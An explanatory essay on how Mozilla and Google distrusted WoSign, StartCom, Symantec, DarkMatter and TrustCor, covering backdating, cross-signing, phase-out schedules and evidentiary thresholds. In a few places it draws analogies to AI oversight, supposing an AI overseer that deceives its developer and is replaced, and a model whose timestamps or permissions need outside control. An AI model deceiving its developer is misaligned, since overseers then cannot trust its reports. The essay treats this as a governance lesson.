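The plan's obvious weakness was that Firefox would decide whether a certificate was new by reading its start date, which WoSign had been falsifying. Mozilla acknowledged this and relied on deterrence. Many people were watching, and if any of them found another backdated certificate, Mozilla would stop trusting all certificates from both companies.

That threat was credible only if somebody was likely to notice a backdated certificate. WoSign had made this easier by adding its certificates from 2015 through early July 2016 to public logs. A certificate that turned up later with a date in that period but no log entry would have looked suspicious. But investigators had only WoSign's word that it had logged everything. The threat would also have weakened as WoSign's old certificates expired, because the company would have had less to lose unless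 it still hoped to be trusted again.

In August, Matt Palmer had proposed a stricter rule in Markham's public discussion thread. Browsers would ignore WoSign's dates, require SCTs for all its certificates, and treat the earliest SCT as the issue date. That would have closed the loophole, but Firefox could not yet check SCTs. Browsers used SCT dates for cutoffs in later cases.

Google came closer to Palmer's idea. Chrome used the same cutoff date as Firefox, but it accepted a certificate dated before the cutoff only if the certificate met Chrome's Certificate Transparency rules or belonged to a site on a list of known customers. Any backdated certificate that Chrome accepted would therefore be either open to public inspection or limited to sites on the list. This protected users better than Firefox's rule but caused more disruption. Whalley warned that some existing certificates would stop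 working, and Ivan Ristic's blog (2017) reports that many websites had problems.

Google also used the list to phase the companies out. The list was based on a ranking of the million most popular websites, and Google shortened it over several releases. CA/Browser Forum (2017) records the plan to drop it in Chrome 61, due in mid-September 2017, and reject all certificates the two companies had issued. Mozilla's *Removing Disabled WoSign and StartCom Certificates from Firefox 58* (2017) set the complete removal later, for January 2018, fifteen months after the cutoff date. Markham had estimated that waiting for all the old certificates to expire would take 39 months.

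A cutoff date for an AI model's work would likewise be reliable only if the timestamps came from a system the model could not write to.

### The CNNIC precedent

Wilson modelled the plan on Mozilla's April 2015 decision about CNNIC, the organisation that runs China's .cn domain. CNNIC had given an intermediate certificate to an Egyptian company, MCS Holdings, which used it to create certificates for Google's sites without permission. Mozilla stopped trusting new CNNIC certificates but continued to accept existing ones.

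Mozilla restricted CNNIC more tightly than WoSign and StartCom, even though WoSign had deliberately broken a rule and lied about it, while CNNIC had handed a dangerous power to a company that misused it. For CNNIC, Mozilla used a list of the domains whose older certificates would still work, so a backdated certificate for any other domain would fail. Wilson wrote that WoSign and StartCom had issued too many certificates to make such a list practical in the time available. Mozilla therefore had to rely on the dates in their certificates, although it had caught them backdating. Google's list for Chrome suggests that Mozilla could have used at least a partial list.

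### How trust can survive a removal

As with DigiNotar, removing a root may not be enough if another trusted CA has cross-signed it by issuing a second certificate for the same name and key. Cross-signing also has good uses. Let's Encrypt, a free CA, relied on a cross-signature from IdenTrust for years while browsers adopted its own root.

Another practical reason to treat the companies together was that StartCom had cross-signed two of WoSign's roots, with signatures valid until the end of 2019, so removing WoSign's roots alone would have left a way around the removal. Firefox's cutoff identified the seven affected roots by name so that it would also cover cross-signed copies. Comodo and the Polish CA Certum revoked their own cross-signatures of WoSign's roots. Mozilla allowed WoSign to sign its future roots with its old ones but not the other way round, because signing an old root with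 a new one would have brought back the old problems.

The plan did not stop an outside CA from helping StartCom. In April 2017 a French CA, Certinomis, cross-signed two intermediates from the new system StartCom was building for its return. *The Boon and Bane of Cross-Signing* found that this created a path around the browsers' cutoffs. Mozilla's *CA/Certinomis Issues* adds that Certinomis made the cross-signatures before StartCom had passed the required audits and took 111 days to disclose them. On the day of the disclosure, Rudenberg (2017) posted links in *StartCom cross-signs disclosed by Certinomis* to 46 certificates that the two intermediates had issued in violation of the Baseline Requirements.

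Certinomis replied in Mozilla's bug tracker that it had kept the cross-signed certificates in a safe until StartCom passed an audit at the end of July. If so, websites could use the cross-signed path for closer to two months than the six the study reports. But once Certinomis handed over the cross-signed certificates, browsers also trusted certificates that StartCom had already misissued. Mozilla blocked the cross-signatures in September. Only 11 affected certificates appeared in the study's traffic data, so the practical damage was probably small. Markham proposed a rule against cross-signing any CA under sanction, and the episode contributed to the browser makers' decision to distrust Certinomis in 2019.

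### How the attempts at readmission ended

StartCom had a chance to return before WoSign if it could prove that WoSign controlled neither its staff nor its code. It applied in 2017, but it had tested its new system by issuing real certificates that broke the rules. In September, Markham (2017) wrote in *StartCom inclusion request* that Mozilla thought StartCom should obviously have used a separate test system. Mozilla was also concerned that someone at StartCom could sit at a terminal and issue arbitrary certificates. Mozilla closed the request, and StartCom never returned to the root store.

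In July 2017, WoSign announced that its new system had passed a security audit by Cure53, a company Mozilla had approved (Wu, 2017, *WoSign new system passed Cure 53 system security audit*). The announcement prompted questions about Richard Wang. WoSign had removed him as chief executive, but he was now chief operating officer, the chief executive's post was vacant, and he had led the development of the new system. Wang replied that Mozilla had required an audit and WoSign had passed it. He was right about the wording of Mozilla's conditions. WoSign had itself promised to remove him, and none of Mozilla's conditions for WoSign restricted who could run the company.

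Ryan Sleevi of Google, who had read the full report, raised a more basic problem with the audit. He said that WoSign's system could not meet the Baseline Requirements as designed, so the company would have to change it substantially, and the audit would then no longer describe the system in use. He advised WoSign to follow Mozilla's sequence: identify the faults, fix them, show compliance and only then commission the security audit.

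WoSign later used Wilson's ticket to describe further changes, including a five-person compliance department that it said could overrule Wang. Mozilla had already closed the ticket as incomplete, to be revisited if WoSign reapplied. WoSign did not return to the root store either.

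## How Symantec was phased out while much of the web relied on it

Symantec, an American security company, was much harder to remove than WoSign. *Tracing Your Roots* (Ma, Austgen et al., 2021) describes it as the largest certificate authority by number of certificates issued when browsers stopped trusting it. Its faults came to light in 2015, and browser makers did not finish removing it until late 2018. Nobody proved that Symantec had lied, but it repeatedly underestimated how many bad certificates it was responsible for, and browser makers eventually stopped relying on its word.

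### From 23 certificates to 30,000

The first bad certificate was an Extended Validation (EV) certificate for google.com that Google had not requested. For EV certificates, the CA also checks the legal identity of the website's owner. Chrome had required CAs to log EV certificates since January 2015, and this one appeared in the logs, SecurityWeek reports. Symantec said its staff had been running tests, and disclosed 23 test certificates covering five organisations, none of which knew about them.

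Sleevi (2015) wrote in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* that Google then found several more certificates using only the logs and a few minutes of work. Symantec checked again and on 12 October reported another 164 certificates for 76 domains, plus 2,458 for domains that nobody had ever registered. Sleevi was concerned that Symantec could not determine the extent of the problem even after Google's alert and its own audit. Google therefore required Symantec to log every certificate it issued from 1 June 2016, and asked it to explain why it had missed the ones Google found. Google also wanted an outside auditor to confirm that nobody could easily alter Symantec's audit logs.

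The second round began in January 2017, when an independent researcher, Andrew Ayer, searched the logs for certificates containing words such as "test". Symantec traced 127 of them to CrossCert, a Korean company that was one of four partners able to check applicants and issue website certificates in Symantec's name. Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues*, a public list of suspected violations, records that CrossCert's employees had overridden warnings in Symantec's system and that Symantec had no process for reviewing the overrides.

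By 23 March, Google was describing at least 30,000 certificates as misissued. Symantec's count was 127, mostly because it counted certificates with a confirmed fault, while Google's figure is close to the total of all active certificates from the four partners. In *Questions for Symantec*, a thread on Mozilla's forum, Symantec listed 10,603 from CrossCert, 13,521 from Certisign, 4,430 from CertSuperior and 2,935 from Certisur, or 31,489 in all.

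Most of these certificates may have been accurate, but Symantec would have struggled to show it. It promised to recheck every CrossCert certificate. For the other three partners, it would recheck only certificates whose paperwork looked deficient, judging by the partners' own records, which Mozilla thought might also be unreliable. Google's number is a fair count of the certificates in doubt, though not of certificates shown to be wrong.

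### Google's first proposal

Google published its proposed sanction on a public forum for Chrome's developers. Chrome would accept new Symantec certificates only if they lasted nine months or less. Over six releases, it would cut the maximum lifetime of existing ones in steps from 33 months to nine. Customers could stay with Symantec, but Symantec would have to recheck them and replace their certificates. Chrome would also stop displaying the extended validation (EV) status of Symantec's certificates for at least a year.

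Google chose a gradual approach because so many websites relied on Symantec. In January 2015 Symantec had issued more than 30% of all valid certificates, and Firefox's usage data showed Symantec certificates in 42% of its certificate checks. Google thought the 42% figure overstated the likely disruption, because busy sites accounted for most of those checks and many of them would replace their certificates in time anyway. Symantec had also bought some of the oldest certificate authorities (CAs), including Verisign and Thawte. Old devices that nobody could update often recognised those CAs' root certificates and few others, so some websites could not easily switch to another CA.

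Website owners objected that Google was punishing them for Symantec's mistakes. One asked how to tell from a list of Chrome versions when a particular site would break. Another suggested starting with milder warnings. Sleevi replied that Google had considered this, but browsers would then keep sending cookies and other private data over connections there was reason to doubt.

### Mozilla's list as a hearing

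Mozilla had not yet proposed a sanction. It gave each suspected violation a letter and published the facts, Symantec's reply and its own conclusion together. Symantec confirmed that the facts were accurate. In *Symantec Conclusions and Next Steps*, Markham (2017) graded the 16 issues then on the list:

| Grade | Issues | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Major | 6 | Symantec let UniCredit, a bank with its own intermediate, break the rules for months |
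| Intermediate | 2 | Symantec signed with SHA-1 after the ban, a month after a similar error |
| Minor | 4 | Symantec issued a certificate with a key that was too short, to keep a customer's service running |
| For information | 1 | Auditors found faults in 2015 |
| Struck | 3 | A researcher alleged that customers could take over one another's certificates |

This process came closer to a hearing than any earlier removal had. Symantec had until 20 April to reply in writing, and some of its replies changed the outcome. It said it could not reproduce an alleged fault that let customers take over one another's certificates, and it asked the researcher for a demonstration. Mozilla found no compelling evidence against Symantec's account and dropped the issue. It also dropped an issue about other partners whose work Symantec had not rechecked, after Symantec said those companies could not issue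 website certificates.

Mozilla also decided that it would be unreasonable to punish Symantec just because the critical 2015 audits existed, since Mozilla had received them without objecting. It called Symantec's decision to close the whole partner programme swift and comprehensive. But it graded the partner failures as major, because Symantec had relied almost entirely on audits to supervise companies with full power to issue certificates, and some of those audits were plainly inadequate.

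The third struck issue concerned two intermediates that could issue website certificates but had never been audited against the Baseline Requirements. Markham removed it on 21 April because Symantec had published further audits. Sleevi objected within hours that Mozilla had made other CAs in the same position get the missing kind of audit. On 25 April, Sleevi added details from Symantec's own documents, which showed that customers could approve Windows server certificates, which browsers would accept for websites, and that the auditors had not examined those customers' checks. Markham restored the issue that day.

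Symantec replied that its technical controls prevented all but one customer from issuing website certificates. Mozilla eventually answered that its policy depends on what an intermediate certificate can do, regardless of what its owner intends. An AI developer could apply the same rule to a model's permissions. If a model can approve payments, for example, the developer would review that ability even if nobody plans to use it.

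The process had obvious weaknesses as a hearing. Markham compiled the allegations, weighed the replies and graded the results. Symantec sent a long document just before the deadline, which left no time for follow-up questions, so he had to make some assumptions. Competitors could take part, and Rob Stradling of Comodo found three intermediate certificates that Symantec should have disclosed. Sleevi helped to restore an issue at Mozilla while proposing a punishment at Google. Publishing everything made these interests easy to see, but nobody independent of the browser makers decided the case. The grades also did not bind Google, which had announced its proposal a month earlier.

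### The argument from dependence

Mozilla let Symantec propose its own remedy, as it had done with WoSign. On 26 April Steve Medin of Symantec posted the company's response, most of which concerned its customers. Symantec had consulted banks, hospitals, retailers and government agencies, and said that such organisations rarely let employees discuss security in public. Its main points were:

- Some devices and mobile apps were "pinned", meaning that their makers had programmed them to accept only certificates from a Symantec root. Replacing a server's certificate would cut them off until someone rewrote their software.
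- Large organisations used Symantec certificates for internal systems that outsiders never saw, and often had no record of all the places that depended on them.
- Planning a move to another CA could take months, or in some cases years.
- Symantec secured more than 80% of the world's e-commerce transactions, a figure for which it gave no source.

Symantec opposed any limit on existing certificates and offered more audits instead. By the end of August, an outside auditor would review all active EV certificates from Symantec and its partners. Symantec would also have quarterly audits until it passed four in a row, and would sell three-month certificates to customers who wanted them. It said that, to its knowledge, its mistakes had harmed no customer.

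The undocumented uses are the most persuasive part of this argument, because no browser maker could measure them. In answers that the CA/Browser Forum (2016) circulated four months earlier, Symantec said it had spent several years warning customers against pinning, or hard-coding particular CAs into their systems. Many had evidently done so anyway, which makes Symantec less responsible for the dependence but also means that some customers knowingly took a risk.

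One reader of Markham's thread pointed out that the argument applied to fewer systems than it seemed to. Pinned payment terminals and other devices that never used a browser did not consult Chrome's root store, so they would keep working after Chrome removed Symantec. Companies could also install the old roots by hand on computers they managed. The difficult cases were servers that had to use the same certificate for both pinned devices and ordinary browsers. The reader thought Symantec was really claiming to be too big to fail, and proposed letting it build new roots while browsers phased out the old ones.

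Richard Wang of WoSign supported Symantec's proposal, writing that his company's customers were still replacing certificates six months after browsers had acted. Sleevi asked him whether browser makers had underestimated the effects on WoSign's customers and, if so, how.

### An independent company takes over

Google met Symantec on 12 May and published a new plan a week later. The plan made large concessions to reduce disruption. It dropped the nine-month limit, kept EV status, and gave companies a setting that would let Chrome accept older certificates on their own machines. But Symantec would have to stop issuing certificates itself until it had built a new system that the major root programs accepted.

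In the meantime, one or more outside companies would do the work as "Managed CAs". Markham (2017), in *Google Plan for Symantec posted*, passed on the conditions:

1. The outside company had to be unaffiliated with Symantec and already run roots that Google's own systems had trusted for at least two years.
2. It had to check every applicant itself. Symantec could collect the paperwork but could not verify it.
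3. Any misissuance would count against both companies, including the outside company's existing business.
4. Symantec's old roots could sign the new intermediates so that old devices would accept them. The new intermediates could not sign anything belonging to the old system.
5. Auditors had to report on periods of no more than 90 days in the first year and six months in the second.

The fourth condition resolved much of the dependence argument. A device pinned to a Symantec root would accept a certificate from the new operator because the chain still ended at that root. Browsers could accept the new intermediates and reject everything else under the same root. This did not help the devices that were pinned to a particular intermediate.

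Google also allowed the new operator to reuse Symantec's earlier checks for a few months, but certificates based on those checks could last only about 13 months. Similarly, a company could replace a deceptive AI overseer with another model behind the same interface. Its other software could then keep running while the new overseer rechecked the old approvals.

Kathleen Wilson supported new infrastructure but doubted that outsiders should run it. Her most serious concerns were about Symantec's third parties, and she thought it would be safer for Symantec to hire staff, do the checks itself and accept more audits. Her objection was reasonable, since Symantec had failed to supervise its partners and the plan brought in another one. Unlike the earlier partners, though, the new company could lose its own place in the root stores, and Symantec would no longer be the only party overseeing it.

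### Two distrust dates

Symantec welcomed the general plan and then asked for more time. In July, Medin (2017) wrote in *Symantec Update on SubCA Proposal* that connecting its systems to another CA's would take about 16 weeks, and that the new operator would need hundreds of people to check applicants. Some bidders wanted Symantec's own staff to keep verifying organisations' identities. He also said that almost 200,000 certificates would need early replacement, in addition to over 34,000 issued before June 2015 and valid beyond June 2018. Another participant suspected that Symantec wanted to delay until all its certificates had expired.

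Google announced its decision on 27 July, and Symantec got most of the time it had asked for:

| Step | Google's plan, May 2017 | Symantec's request, July 2017 | Google's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside company starts issuing | 8 August 2017 | 1 December 2017 | 1 December 2017 |
| Chrome rejects certificates from before June 2015 | 31 August 2017 | 1 May 2018 | 17 April 2018 |
| Chrome rejects those from June 2015 to May 2016 | 18 January 2018 | 1 May 2018 | 17 April 2018 |
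| Chrome rejects the rest of the old system's certificates | No date | No date | 23 October 2018 |

Symantec had also urged browser makers to consider delaying the middle two steps until February 2019, but Google declined. Google explained its choice of April in its decision, which Markham (2017) reposted in *Final Decision by Google on Symantec*. It had ruled out an October 2017 release because websites would have too little notice, and the next three releases because they overlapped with, or came too close to, the end of the year, when many companies freeze changes to their systems.

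Unlike the WoSign cutoff, the first Symantec cutoff gave the company no reason to backdate certificates. Chrome first rejected certificates issued before June 2016, because the 2015 sanction required later ones to be in public logs. Chrome would have rejected a certificate backdated to before June 2016, and one with a later date needed a log's timestamp. Anyone could check the newer certificates for mistakes, so it was less risky for Google to give websites until October 2018 to replace them.

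Mozilla had wanted the first cutoff on 1 December 2017. Markham considered going ahead of Google but warned that Firefox would then face the compatibility risk first, and Mozilla settled on May 2018. Google had noted in March that users often blame the browser when it is the only one to reject a site. This gives a strict root program a reason to wait for a more lenient one. Microsoft later announced its own phase-out, noting that Google, Mozilla and Apple had done the same.

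### The sale to DigiCert

On 2 August 2017, six days after Google's decision, the American CA DigiCert announced that it was buying Symantec's certificate business, including its staff, systems and roots. It would also take over issuance on 1 December as the outside company. DigiCert had auditors examine the former Symantec operation, at sites in five countries, for the year from 1 November 2017 (DigiCert, 2019).

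Google had required an operator independent of Symantec, but after the purchase that operator, DigiCert, also owned Symantec's roots and employed the people whose work was in question. However, DigiCert ran its own established system and accepted the deadlines. Browser makers still withdrew trust from the old roots, which was sensible because the sale did nothing to correct certificates that Symantec and its partners had already issued. Symantec no longer needed to regain trust by building a new system of its own, because it had left the business.

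### Exemptions for Google and Apple

Some companies ran their own intermediate certificate authorities under Symantec's roots. In October 2017, *Mozilla’s Plan for Symantec Roots* (Markham, 2017) proposed exempting one belonging to Google and seven belonging to Apple from the distrust. Nobody had questioned how the two companies ran them, and Markham thought a year was too short for them to move, because their products might be pinned to Symantec's roots and they might have to test large numbers of devices.

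Mozilla preferred to keep three Symantec roots in its root store and write code to reject everything under them except the eight exempted intermediates. It could have added the intermediates to the store temporarily, but it feared that people would come to treat them as permanent. Mozilla also wanted Google and Apple to get cross-signatures from more than one CA, so that they would not depend on a single supplier again.

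The reasons for the exemption were sound, but the two companies it benefited, Google and Apple, ran root programs themselves. Mozilla invited others in the same position to come forward. Peter Bowen, a participant in the discussion, replied that ordinary companies also had pinned devices. Those companies had to rely on DigiCert's new intermediates, while Google and Apple could keep their existing ones for longer.

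### Mozilla's late delay

Websites were slow to replace their Symantec certificates, although DigiCert offered new ones for free. In July 2018, 3.5% of the million most popular sites still used certificates that Firefox was about to reject, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Mozilla Delay Distrust with Continued Symantec Certificate Use*. In September, *Majority of Companies Prepared for Upcoming Chrome 70 Distrust* (Rowley, 2018) put the figure at 1–2%.

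Mozilla had planned the final step in distrusting Symantec's certificates for Firefox 63 in October. *Delaying Further Symantec TLS Certificate Distrust* announced a delay to Firefox 64, later that year, because well over 1% of the top million sites were still affected. Mozilla thought their owners either did not know about the deadline or were waiting until the last moment. It kept the block in Nightly, a test version of Firefox with tens of thousands of users, so that some site owners might hear about the problem before most visitors saw an error.

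The delay spared Firefox users many security warnings but left them exposed to the old certificates for longer. It also rewarded site owners who had put off replacing their certificates. But most of the old certificates had been replaced during the fifteen months' notice, and a short delay for the rest seems reasonable because it avoided teaching people to click through security warnings.

### Copies that could only switch trust on or off

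When Mozilla announced its plan in 2017, a reader named David Illsley asked what would happen to other software that used Mozilla's root list. Firefox would have special code to accept some certificates under a Symantec root and reject others. Software that copied only the list might accept or reject the wrong certificates.

Ma and colleagues later collected 619 versions of root stores from ten providers, compared them over time, and found that this had happened. Android, Ubuntu, NodeJS (a widely used programming platform) and the other Linux systems in the study all used copies of Mozilla's list. These copies could only include a root or leave it out, so they could not reproduce the setting Mozilla added to its list in 2020 to partly distrust 12 Symantec roots.

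Debian and Ubuntu, two related versions of Linux, removed 11 of the 12 roots within days and kept one, apparently by mistake. The removal was harsher than Mozilla's decision and broke so much software that users complained and Debian restored the roots. Debian's users then fully trusted the Symantec roots again, including for certificates that Mozilla's list would have rejected. NodeJS skipped the update, so it also kept two unrelated roots that Mozilla had removed in the same version. Alpine Linux and Android had not adopted that version when the study ended.

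A company that resells an AI model could run into the same problem. If the developer barred the model from approving other models' code but still allowed its other uses, a reseller that could only switch the model on or off would have to block all its uses or none.

Debian's removal also broke NuGet, a Microsoft tool programmers use to install software packages. NuGet had been using the roots copied from Mozilla to check who had signed a package and when. But Mozilla no longer approved any roots for signing software, and it had never approved any for timestamps.

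## Why DarkMatter and TrustCor lost trust without proof of harm

Mozilla acted against the certificate authorities DarkMatter in 2019 and TrustCor in 2022, mainly because of the businesses they were connected to. Earlier, DigiNotar, WoSign and Symantec had lost trust over certificates that they, their partners or an intruder had issued. Press reports tied DarkMatter to a hacking operation for the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and researchers tied TrustCor to a company that distributed spyware. Nobody showed that either had used a certificate to spy on anyone.

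### The allegations against DarkMatter

In December 2017, DarkMatter, a cybersecurity company in Abu Dhabi, asked Mozilla to add four roots, two for its own business and two for the UAE. Browsers already accepted DarkMatter's certificates because the CA QuoVadis had signed intermediate certificates for it and had recently handed over control of them. These had no technical limits on which websites DarkMatter could sign for.

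In January 2019 Reuters reported that DarkMatter had supplied staff for Project Raven, a secret hacking unit working for an Emirati intelligence agency. *Mozilla Blocks UAE Bid to Become an Internet Security Guardian* (Schectman and Bing, 2019) describes the unit's targets as human rights activists, journalists and officials of rival governments. Former members told Reuters that many DarkMatter executives knew nothing about the unit, which worked away from headquarters.

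Wayne Thayer, who managed Mozilla's CA program, opened a public discussion on 22 February. In *DarkMatter Concerns*, Thayer (2019) wrote that Mozilla had no direct evidence of misused certificates, but that the reports suggested misuse was "likely to occur, if it has not already". He asked whether Mozilla should block DarkMatter's intermediates and refuse its roots.

### A missing bit

Within minutes, a participant named Corey Bonnell pointed out a technical fault. Under the Baseline Requirements, every certificate's serial number must contain at least 64 random bits. This makes a certificate's contents hard to predict, which protects against the kind of forgery that had made SHA-1 unsafe. Bonnell eventually checked 235 DarkMatter certificates and found that every serial number was 64 bits long and started with a zero bit. If all 64 bits had been random, the probability of this would have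 been 1 in 2²³⁵.

DarkMatter's software generated 64 random bits and discarded any result that started with a one, because it would be a negative number under the certificate standard. This halved the possible values, leaving 63 random bits. DarkMatter argued that it had still met the rule as written, but dropped this argument after Ryan Sleevi of Google produced the old CA/Browser Forum discussions behind the rule. It then replaced the certificates.

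These certificates were misissued, but the fault is almost no evidence of spying. The software's maker called it a compliance problem, not a security problem. DarkMatter's lawyer, Benjamin Gabriel, pointed out that Google was replacing some of its own certificates for the same reason.

Participants found a few other errors. Two certificates were missing a website's name from a field where the rules required it, one listed an address that could not exist, and two old intermediate certificates had a badly written restriction. Jonathan Rudenberg, who raised some of these errors, said none was obviously malicious. Sleevi was more concerned about how DarkMatter handled the errors. He thought its explanations read more like excuses, and DarkMatter never filed the incident report that Mozilla's reviewers had requested for the two certificates with the missing name.

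### What DarkMatter answered

Scott Rea, who ran DarkMatter's certificate business, said that the company did only defensive security work. DarkMatter had passed two years of audits and had published all its website certificates in public logs before this was required. Its chief executive wrote to Mozilla that the press coverage was misleading. Rudenberg noticed that the letter contained no direct denial of the reports, and that "defensive" has no fixed meaning in this field.

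Gabriel was more specific, saying that the articles described events from before DarkMatter existed and relied on anonymous or self-interested sources. Thayer had also cited a security researcher's account of a job interview with DarkMatter. Gabriel replied that the company had made no such offer, had never employed the people named as interviewers and had no office at the supposed interview location. These claims could be checked, and nobody in the discussion refuted them, but they concern only one of Thayer's sources.

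Rea's assurance was weaker evidence than it may seem, even if he was sincere. If many executives did not know about Project Raven, Rea, who headed the certificate business, may not have known either.

The logs were also a weaker safeguard than Rea suggested. Firefox did not yet require certificates to be logged, so DarkMatter could have issued an unlogged certificate that Firefox would accept.

DigiCert, which had bought QuoVadis, could have revoked the intermediates itself. It said it did not revoke on allegations alone, partly to resist government pressure, but that it would act on direct evidence or a formal request from a root program.

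### Mozilla's reasons for refusing

On 9 July 2019, Thayer recommended refusing DarkMatter's roots and blocking its intermediates. SecurityWeek's *Mozilla Moves to Deny UAE Firm’s Root Inclusion Request* reports that he declined to consider DarkMatter's possible benefits because Mozilla had changed its policy the year before to consider only the risk to typical users. He acknowledged "solid arguments on both sides" but concluded that trusting DarkMatter was a significant risk.

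DarkMatter had meanwhile moved its certificate business to a new company, DigitalTrust. This did not reassure Thayer, because DarkMatter's founder, Faisal Al Bannai, controlled both companies.

Kathleen Wilson, who made the final decision, agreed with Thayer. She compared Mozilla to someone asked to guarantee a stranger's large loan, who should refuse unless very sure of the borrower because they will have no recourse if the borrower defaults. She cited CNNIC, which she had approved despite reports linking it to surveillance, because nobody could show that it had broken Mozilla's rules. Mozilla later sanctioned CNNIC in 2015.

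The CNNIC case supports Wilson's argument less well than she suggests. Objectors had feared that CNNIC would spy for the Chinese government, but an Egyptian customer misused CNNIC's intermediate certificate. Refusing to trust CNNIC would have prevented the incident, though not for the reason the objectors gave.

Blocking the intermediates meant that Firefox would reject the certificates of more than 275 websites. Mozilla still allowed DarkMatter to sell certificates under another CA if that CA held the keys and checked who controlled each website. DarkMatter could then serve local customers without being able to impersonate other sites.

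### The appeal

DarkMatter and DigitalTrust appealed to Mozilla's board of directors. Mozilla passed the appeal to its technical leadership committee, which rejected it on 24 February 2020, more than seven months after the decision. Rescorla (2020), in *Top Level Module Committee Response to Dark Matter Root Inclusion Request Appeal*, set out the committee's answers to each ground:

| Ground of appeal | The committee's answer |
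|---|---|
| Participants and Thayer had conflicts of interest | Participants only gave advice, and the supposed link between Thayer's pay and Google's interests was "tenuous at best" |
| Thayer framed the discussion unfairly | He had stated his reasons and invited comment, as the process required |
| He abused his discretion | The decision was within it |
| Mozilla discriminated against the UAE and ignored clean audits | Audits are a minimum, and people in the UAE could get certificates elsewhere |
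| The law treats companies with the same owner as separate | The question was practical: whether one company's misconduct reflected on the other |
| Mozilla broke competition law | The committee was not the right body to decide this |

The committee said it would overrule Thayer only if he had been clearly wrong or the process had been seriously flawed. It therefore asked whether he could reasonably believe the press reports, and did not investigate whether they were true. DarkMatter received reasons for the decision and a second review, but no independent finding on the accusation behind it.

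### What researchers found at TrustCor

TrustCor was a small CA registered in Panama, with three roots in Mozilla's store. It also ran MsgSafe, an encrypted email service. In early November 2022 Joel Reardon, a professor at the University of Calgary, posted evidence on Mozilla's forum connecting TrustCor to Measurement Systems, a company that supplied code for Android apps. Reardon and a colleague, Serge Egelman, had found spyware in that code.

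The two companies had the same corporate officers, and one firm had registered both companies' web domains. The researchers also found the spyware in a test version of MsgSafe's app. In every other app they had examined, the spyware's code was scrambled to hide how it worked, but MsgSafe's copy was readable. This suggested someone working on MsgSafe had unusually close access to the spyware's makers.

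IT Brew's *Mozilla, Microsoft ditch root certificate authority under cloud of suspicion* (2022) relays the Washington Post's finding that TrustCor's postal address was a mail drop at a UPS store in Toronto. The company's website still listed an executive who had died months earlier.

Google found no sign of misissuance in TrustCor's certificates. But TrustCor's auditor worked for no other publicly trusted CA, and the audit reports placed the company's operations in Toronto, while TrustCor's own documents placed its data centres in Phoenix. Google also found that few websites relied on TrustCor. About 35% of the addresses in its certificates were publicly reachable, and 59% of those, roughly a fifth of the total, used a TrustCor certificate.

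### TrustCor's answers

On 8 November Wilson posted a list of questions and gave TrustCor two weeks to answer. She also stated in advance that Mozilla would keep trusting TrustCor if it showed that the accusations had no merit. If the concerns proved justified, Mozilla would reject TrustCor's new certificates and later remove its roots, or remove them sooner if there was any sign that certificates had been misused.

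McPherson (2022), in *False Claims and Media*, defended what she called TrustCor's "exemplary, fully-audited" record. Rachel McPherson, who managed its certificate operations, then answered Wilson's questions over several posts:

| Subject | TrustCor's answer | Mozilla's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Spyware in MsgSafe | Developers added the code while testing an app that TrustCor never fully released | A developer TrustCor hired had access to the spyware's source code and could change MsgSafe |
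| Ownership | The companies had shared passive investors until mid-2021, and a founder's illness and death had slowed the paperwork | They had shared officers until at least 2021, and TrustCor's finance chief had worked for the owners of both |
| Separation | An agreement kept investors away from the certificate business | The same person ran the certificate business and MsgSafe |
| Benefit to users | TrustCor's certificates supported MsgSafe | MsgSafe's faults undermined that benefit |

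One of those faults was that TrustCor told MsgSafe users it could not read their email, even though the web version sent messages to its servers in readable form.

On 30 November, Wilson announced that Firefox would reject TrustCor certificates dated after that day. Mozilla would remove the roots once the existing website certificates had expired. She relied on facts that TrustCor had not disputed, several of which came from McPherson's answers. She said there was no evidence of misissued certificates. In her view, a company whose owners and operations were so closely tied to a malware distributor should not be a CA.

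Microsoft set an earlier cutoff of 1 November, according to gHacks' *Mozilla and Microsoft distrust TrustCor root certificates in their browsers*. Google (2023) says it announced Chrome's decision on 15 December, after losing confidence in TrustCor's ability to uphold the principles Google expects of a CA. McPherson said TrustCor was "incredibly disappointed" by Mozilla's decision, but there is no known appeal.

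### How much proof was enough

In both decisions, Mozilla required a credible reason to expect misuse rather than proof of it, and left the CA to remove the doubt. Rescorla wrote that a company involved in hacking would not necessarily issue false certificates, but that this did "not seem implausible either". The argument for such a very low threshold is that a single dishonest CA can impersonate any website, while a CA that is refused loses a business opportunity it had no right to.

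Mozilla treated a CA's benefits differently in the two cases. In 2019 Thayer excluded them from the decision, but in 2022 Wilson asked TrustCor to describe its benefits and weighed them against the risks. Her approach seems better, because almost every CA carries some risk, and a root program that considers only risk has no clear limit on which CAs to distrust.

The evidence against TrustCor was also much stronger than the evidence against DarkMatter. Mozilla had to choose between DarkMatter's denials and press reports that it could not check. In TrustCor's case, anyone could inspect the app, and the company confirmed much of the other evidence. Neither case had evidence as conclusive as the timestamps that exposed WoSign's backdating. A company choosing an AI overseer could apply the same low threshold. It could reject a model because a closely related one had deceived its developer, without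 proving anything about the new model's intentions.

### Guilt by association and unequal treatment

Critics said that Mozilla had replaced rules that any applicant could meet with a judgement about character. Matthew Hardeman, a regular participant in the discussion, compared this to a bank that turns down one of two borrowers with the same credit score because he seems shady. Critics also objected to the reliance on journalism. Hardeman and Sleevi both cited a recent Bloomberg story about spy chips in Supermicro's computer hardware as a reason to treat even well-known outlets with caution.

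Hardeman also argued that Mozilla had treated other CAs more leniently. Sectigo, formerly Comodo's certificate business, had until recently belonged to an investment firm that also owned the spyware maker NSO Group. Symantec had bought Blue Coat, whose products companies use to inspect traffic. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all ran CAs and did business with the US military. Mozilla had not removed any of them for these connections. It had also accepted TeliaSonera, a Nordic telecoms company, after the company's other activities drew reports similar to those about CNNIC, and still trusted it in 2019.

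Some government-linked CAs had worse records with certificates than DarkMatter. ICP-Brasil, Brazil's state certificate system, announced in August 2024 that it would stop issuing website certificates, yet in November it issued an unauthorised one for google.com. Its trouble following basic rules had been visible in public logs for years, but Microsoft still trusted it. This is good evidence that browser makers as a group are inconsistent, but weaker evidence that Mozilla was unfair, since each root program makes its own decisions.

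Sleevi replied that Sectigo and NSO had shared an investor but operated separately, and that Symantec had given assurances that Blue Coat could not reach its keys. He thought DarkMatter's statements left too much room for interpretation. His distinction between shared ownership and shared operations works well for TrustCor, because a shared developer and shared code connected the businesses in practice. It is less convincing for DarkMatter, where the main evidence of a continuing link was that one man controlled both companies.

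Another participant, Alex Gaynor, defended the different treatment of American companies, arguing that courts and elections constrain the US government more than the UAE's. Nick Lamb answered that US officials had tortured prisoners and had not faced trial, and that users needed protection from both governments.

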